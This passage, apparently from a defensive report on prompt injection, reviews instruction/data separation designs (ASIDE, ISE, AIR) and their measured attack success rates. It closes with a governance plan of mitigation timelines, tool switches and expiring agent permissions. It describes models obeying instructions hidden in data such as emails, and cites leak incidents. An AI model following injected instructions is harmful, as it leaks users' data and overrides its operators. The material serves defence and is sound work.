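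Inside the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could tell instructions from data with 100% accuracy from the start of processing. Even with that information available, the model often followed instructions in the data. Attacks on the harder benchmark succeeded 47.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the ordinary version.

This also changes how to read Pant and colleagues' proof, which starts from the difficulty of recovering where a piece of text came from. Recovering the source completely, at least in the early layers, was not enough. A design that physically prevents data from affecting certain decisions would be different, because it would not depend on the model using the source label.

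*Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025), which introduced AIR, argues that adding the label only at the input was a weakness of earlier designs. Zverev and colleagues found some support for this, since the effect of ISE's shift faded in later layers, though the effect of ASIDE's rotation lasted better. The two groups used different attacks, so their results don't show whether AIR or ASIDE is stronger.

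AIR's tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and ASIDE's models were also small, so neither result shows that the method would work in a frontier model. ASIDE's tests also used single exchanges in which it was known in advance which text was data. This is harder to determine for an agent, which works in many steps and reads its own earlier output. If it summarises a stranger's email and consults the summary an hour later, the designer has to decide whether the summary counts as data. Labelling it as data would be safer, but an agent that treated all its own notes that way might be unable to follow its own plan.

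If one of these designs works at full size, it could spread quickly. ASIDE needs no new pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. A developer changes how the model embeds data and then trains it on ordinary examples, and both steps could fit into a normal release. Companies that build on hosted models can't train the models themselves (*ResumeShield*, 2026), so they would have to wait for that release.

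### A plan with four dates

The company with the mail assistant can't control most of this, but it can decide who tracks each timeline. The dates below are examples.

| Clock | Owner | Date | What triggers an earlier review |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mitigation | Incident lead | Turn off the affected tool within a day; install a narrower measure within 30 days | A confirmed leak, or a new report of an attack that works on the current model |
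| Stable mitigation | Head of testing | 90 days after the first mitigation | The assistant completes noticeably fewer ordinary tasks, or an old attack works again |
| Redesign | Lead architect, with a named contact at the model's developer | A decision every six months | A developer offers a separate channel for data, or a separation design survives adaptive attacks in a full-size model |
| Replacement | Head of operations | An end date for each model version and each agent, set on the day it goes live | The assistant gets a new tool, or the developer announces the end of support |

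The 30 days for a narrower measure are realistic if the model's developer responds as quickly as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, so the company using the assistant can't rely on its suppliers for a first-day response. It needs its own switch that turns off a single tool without shutting down the whole assistant.

The company can't schedule an invention, so the redesign date is a date for making a decision. Every six months, the architect should ask the developer what has changed and whether an outside team has tested it. If the only change is a lower attack rate, the architect should include it in the estimate of accepted risk, but it doesn't justify new permissions.

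Before replacing any models, the head of operations needs a list of every agent the company runs, which model each one uses, what it can access and who approved that access. The list should also include copies of open-weight models, because no supplier will retire them for the company.

If nobody renews the decision by the set date, the assistant should automatically lose the permission. Someone who still needs it will soon ask for it back, and whoever grants it then has to formally accept the risk as it stands that day.
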